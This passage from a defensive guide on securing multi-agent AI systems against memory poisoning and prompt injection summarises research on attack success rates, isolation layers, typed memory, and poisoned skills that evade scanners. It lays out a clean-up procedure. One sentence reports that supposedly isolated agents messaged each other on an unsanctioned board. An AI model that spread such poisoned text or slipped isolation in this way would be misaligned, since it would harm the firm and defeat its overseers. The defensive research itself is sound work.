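Removing a single permission helped only partly. When an agent could not send messages, the hostile text stayed in its files but did not spread. When it could not write files, the text spread but did not persist. Blocking both stopped the attack but would also stop much of an agent's normal work. Zha and Wang therefore focus on the sequence in which an agent saves untrusted text, reads it again later, and then does something risky.

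### Memory with fixed formats and little authority

For long-term memory, they propose two stores. Everything a model writes goes into a store of candidates, which the software never loads automatically. An ordinary program moves a candidate into trusted memory only if it passes five checks:

- It fits a fixed format.
- It comes from a permitted source.
- It applies only to permitted users or tasks.
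- It has no more authority than the firm's limit allows.
- It expires within a set time.

The model can propose an entry but can't approve it. The formats have no place for permissions, commands or instructions about future behaviour. The software gives agents only selected fields from an approved entry, never the original text. For example, the firm could define a format for a supplier's closing day, with a supplier number, a weekday and an expiry date. An entry could then record that the supplier closes on Fridays, but no field could hold an instruction such as "Pay this supplier without a second check".

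If the firm defined a format for bank accounts, a false account number in that format would pass the first check. The source check could reject a false number that came from an outside email, but not one that an attacker entered with the approval agent's stolen credential.

To cover other routes, the software prevents agents from changing their core instruction files. It also stops an agent from loading a file that contains untrusted text while the agent can still take risky actions. After reading an email or web page, an agent can summarise or classify it, but needs approval for risky actions, such as messaging another agent, until it starts with a fresh context or an outside check clears the material.

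This defence blocked every attack that Zha and Wang had demonstrated, but they tested it on only one of the three platforms and reported no tests against attacks redesigned to get around it. They also prove that hostile text can't be saved, reread and then used to trigger a risky action, provided the software intercepts every relevant read and action and never loses a label. They report that normal work continued, but give no figures for delays or refused requests. The disruption could be considerable for the firm's intake agent, which reads outside email all day and would need a fresh session for almost every message.

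### Isolation, layer by layer

Operating systems have long had to let people share a computer without letting them read each other's files or damage the system. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) apply methods from operating systems to agents. In their comparison, the language model is an untrusted user, skills are the programs it runs, and the software around the model is the kernel, the core of an operating system that decides what each program may access. They argue that this software should enforce its limits even when someone manipulates the model, as a kernel does when a user has been tricked.

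They tested this with 16 attacks on four open-source agents. OpenClaw is the most popular, IronClaw is a version built for security, Nanobot is deliberately small, and Nvidia's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a container. The attacks came from a person allowed to message the agent or from an installed skill. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries. The table shows how many of the attacks that applied to each agent succeeded.

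| Protection under attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of tool calls | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation of users and skills | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandbox | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Network limits | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Protection of logs | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

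The same number of attacks succeeded against Nanobot as against IronClaw, but Nanobot had the lower success rate among attacks that applied to it. However, the researchers had turned on Nanobot's sandbox, which is off by default.

The main tests used the model Qwen3.5. With GPT-5.5, only five of the 16 attacks worked on OpenClaw, while six worked on IronClaw. Pirch and colleagues conclude that the choice of model makes little difference to a substantial part of the attacks. The IronClaw results support this better than the OpenClaw results do. But the researchers did not adapt the OpenClaw attacks to GPT-5.5, so a determined attacker might do better. A stronger model can reduce the risk, but the firm still needs limits that work when the model makes a mistake.

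As a first layer of isolation, the firm should keep a separate store for each user and task, because all four tested agents let one user obtain another's data. The firm's memory service should select the store from the employee's login so that the model can't choose a different one. Each task also needs a fresh context, because the agents kept the results of successive tool calls in the same context, where hostile output from one tool could affect how the agent used the next.

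Skills should run in a sandbox that contains only the files they need and is deleted when the task ends. The sandbox should have no credentials and no access to the agent's program, settings or logs. IronClaw withstood four of the five sandbox attacks, but the fifth changed its settings. An attack in which one skill reads private data that another left in a file worked on all three agents where it applied.

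Each program should be able to connect only to a list of approved network addresses. The invoice reader needs no network access, and the payment service may need to reach only the bank. These limits have to cover email and chat as well as websites. NemoClaw blocked visits to arbitrary web addresses, but an attacker could still use it, like the other three agents, to message a stranger. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board.

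Finally, sensitive actions should run in a separate process. In all four agents, the code that controlled access to files had the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text, so an attacker who took over one could interfere with the other. The firm should run its payment service under a different account, and preferably on a different computer. Only that service should have the bank credential, and no agent should be able to change the service's code or rules. Because attackers could alter the logs of three of the four agents, the firm should also keep its logs on a separate system that accepts new records but doesn't allow changes to existing ones.

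### How far one entry can reach

Counting the routes between agents shows the effect of separate stores. With one common store, a note by the intake agent can reach all four agents, including the intake agent itself. Each agent can write text that the other three may read, so there are 4 × 3 = 12 one-way routes between different agents.

Now suppose each agent has its own store. For every invoice, the intake agent fills in a typed record with the supplier number, order number, invoice number, amount, currency and due date. The approval agent adds a decision and passes the record to the payment agent. The agents have no other way to communicate.

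| What to count | Common store | Separate stores with a typed record |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that can read the intake agent's note | 4 | 1 |
| Agents that can receive a value taken from the note | 4 | 3 |
| Routes for free text between different agents | 12 | 0 |
| Routes for typed records | 0 | 2 |

The false bank notice no longer reaches the payment agent, because the record has no field for an account number. But a false amount can still get through. If a hostile email leads the intake agent to record 4,800 euros instead of 4,200, the record is valid and passes through the approval agent to the payment agent. The payment service's check against orders and deliveries then has to catch the error, and it will fail if the attacker has also falsified the order.

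These counts depend on keeping other routes closed. A "comments" field or a chat channel between the agents would let free text through. The research agent also reads web pages, so it can pick up false claims that didn't come from the intake agent, and employees may pass those claims on.

Separate stores also reduce the number of people an entry can mislead. If 30 employees use the research agent with a common store, a false entry from one person's conversation can affect all 30. If each employee has their own store, it can affect only that person's later sessions until someone shares the entry.

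### When sharing is the point

The firm gave its agents a common memory so that each could use what the others had learned, and typed records limit what they can share. If a supplier tells the intake agent that its warehouse is closed for repairs until March, the approval agent might need to know this when it checks an invoice for a February delivery, but the typed record has no field for it. Zha and Wang accept that fixed formats make memory less expressive and call this an intentional trade-off.

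Processing payments doesn't require most of this free text. If warehouse closures matter often enough, the firm can add a field for them. It can also keep a shared library that every agent can read, but where only an employee can add information after checking it. The objection is harder to answer for research agents whose main product is prose, but they can share free text if none of them can spend money, change permissions or contact outsiders.

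*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a middle course that keeps the common store. An agent's new entry starts as a draft that other agents normally can't see. The software checks the entry's evidence, dates, permissions and conflicts with other entries before making it available. It also blocks irreversible actions while such drafts are pending. In a customer-service example, an agent can't issue a refund while the entry recording that the order qualifies is still a draft.

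MemTX was the only one of nine methods that never led to a harmful refund in 24 simulated cases, each run with five models. In a larger test with 90 cases, every method allowed between 91% and 98% of legitimate actions, so MemTX did not prevent harm simply by refusing more. But the researchers wrote these cases to test the failures that MemTX addresses. Even its strictest setting requires only one fully checked entry in memory, and that entry may have nothing to do with the proposed action, so the firm would still need the supplier register.

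### Why deleting the bad entry is not enough

Some agents turn records of past work into reusable skills. For example, an agent that has processed several invoices might write itself a procedure for the next one. A poisoned record can put a harmful step into the new skill, which the software stores separately from the record. *SkillJack* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when someone then deletes the poisoned record.

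In one paper's experiment, an agent attempted 25 tasks that could trigger a harmful skill. The attack succeeded on ten tasks before the poisoned records were deleted and on eight afterwards, which the paper reports as 80% survival. Deleting the records did not change the stored skills, so the small drop may only reflect variation in which skills the agent chose.

Eight out of ten comes from a small sample and is consistent with a true survival rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The researchers used a single model and judged success by whether the selected skill appeared to break a rule, without carrying out its actions. The exact percentage therefore matters less than the mechanism, which is that deleting a record doesn't affect a separate skill unless the software tracks that one came from the other.

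The new skills were also harder to recognise. A language model flagged 98.5% of the 65 original poisoned records but only 11.4% of the 264 skills that one system derived from them. Some of those skills may have contained only harmless parts of the records, so the figures probably overstate how much the attack concealed. Even so, the firm can't expect a scan that recognised the original entry to find everything derived from it.

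Deletion can work well when the poison has not spread. In *MemPoison*, Wang and colleagues deleted a planted entry and let the agent search its memory again. More than 90% of the answers the entry had corrupted became clean.

Asking an agent to clean up its own memory is less reliable. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. Malicious content persisted in memory in 84.2% of cases. The researchers then asked the agent to clean up its memory, without identifying the bad content. The agent succeeded in only 56.1% of the poisoned cases, where success meant removing or correcting that content and preserving all the genuine memories it needed to keep. A language model judged the results and agreed with human reviewers about 91% of the time.

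Clean-up software can do better when it uses provenance, the record of where each entry came from. *memorywire* (2026) compares seven procedures on a memory with 30 planted entries. The score rewards removing the poison, keeping genuine entries and preventing the poison from returning, so doing nothing and deleting everything both score zero. Deleting entries from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64, while a set of content detectors scored 0.036. The test comes from the memory software's developers, and the winning procedure uses that software's source labels.

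That procedure would miss the attacker's entry in the firm's memory because the entry carries the approval agent's name. No automatic procedure in the test removed instructions embedded in otherwise genuine entries from trusted sources without also destroying genuine information, so a person has to separate the instructions from the information.

### The clean-up, step by step

Few systems automate the whole process. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found that systems are getting better at detecting corrupted memory but can undo its effects much less often. It found almost no work on rolling back several agents together. The firm should therefore prepare its own procedure and practise it before an attack.

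Suppose a supplier complains that it has not received a payment, and the firm discovers the false entry.

1. **Stop writes and payments.** Make the memory read-only for all agents and pause the payment service. Suspend scheduled tasks, automatic merging and any software that creates skills from past work, because these can make more copies. Save the memory, skills and logs where no agent can read them. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) asks whether a firm can remove poisoned memory without losing the evidence needed for an audit, and a sealed copy is one way to do so.

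2. **Disconnect the skill and revoke the keys.** Remove the invoice reader before issuing new credentials, or it may steal those as well. Cancel the approval agent's credential and all the delegation tokens it has issued. The skill could read other files on the same computer, so replace every credential stored there and rebuild the computer from a clean installation.

3. **Trace the descendants.** Begin with everything that anyone wrote using the stolen credential since the firm installed the skill. Connection logs may help separate the attacker's entries from the real agent's. Then follow the provenance links forwards to summaries, merged entries, new skills, messages and payments. The method in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) follows recorded dependencies, so an entry doesn't become suspect just because an agent wrote it after the bad one. If the links are incomplete,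 treat everything from a session that read the bad entry as suspect until someone has checked it.

4. **Roll back or repair.** MemTX treats each kind of descendant differently. It withdraws false facts, sets summaries aside so that the software can rebuild them from genuine sources, and marks reversible actions for correction. It can only record an irreversible action, such as a completed payment, so the firm also has to call its bank. Restoring an old copy of the whole memory is simpler but loses more. If the agents save 200 entries a day and the attack began 30 days ago, this would discard about 6,000 entries, most of them probably genuine.

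5. **Retest before restarting.** On a separate copy of the system, ask each agent to handle the affected supplier and some similar ones, in new sessions and without mentioning the attack. Check that the false account number no longer appears and that the genuine facts are still there. Repeat the tests after automatic merging has run again. Test all the defences together, because they can interfere with one another. In a small test by Ying and colleagues, no attacks succeeded in 15 tasks with a monitor alone, but two succeeded when the researchers also screened the skills beforehand. That difference could be due to chance. Restart the payment service last.

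6. **Record what remains uncertain.** *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends listing the stores and descendants checked, the tests performed, any remaining traces, and anything the investigators could not reach. A claim of recovery covers only the descendants they found.

Tracing is the weakest part of this procedure. In one group of MemTX tests, agents copied private information into a shared summary without recording where it came from. All nine methods, including MemTX, failed every case because the software had no link to follow. The firm can narrow this gap by having its software list everything in an agent's context as a source, as the earlier rule for provenance labels requires. Some harmless entries will then look suspect during a clean-up, but the firm can check and restore them.

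The firm can't clean another company's memory. If its agents have sent false information to the outside shipping agent, the firm should tell the logistics company which messages to disregard and ask it to trace its own copies. Until the logistics company confirms that it has done so, the firm should treat the shipping agent's replies on those subjects as unverified, because they could bring the false information back into the firm's cleaned memory.
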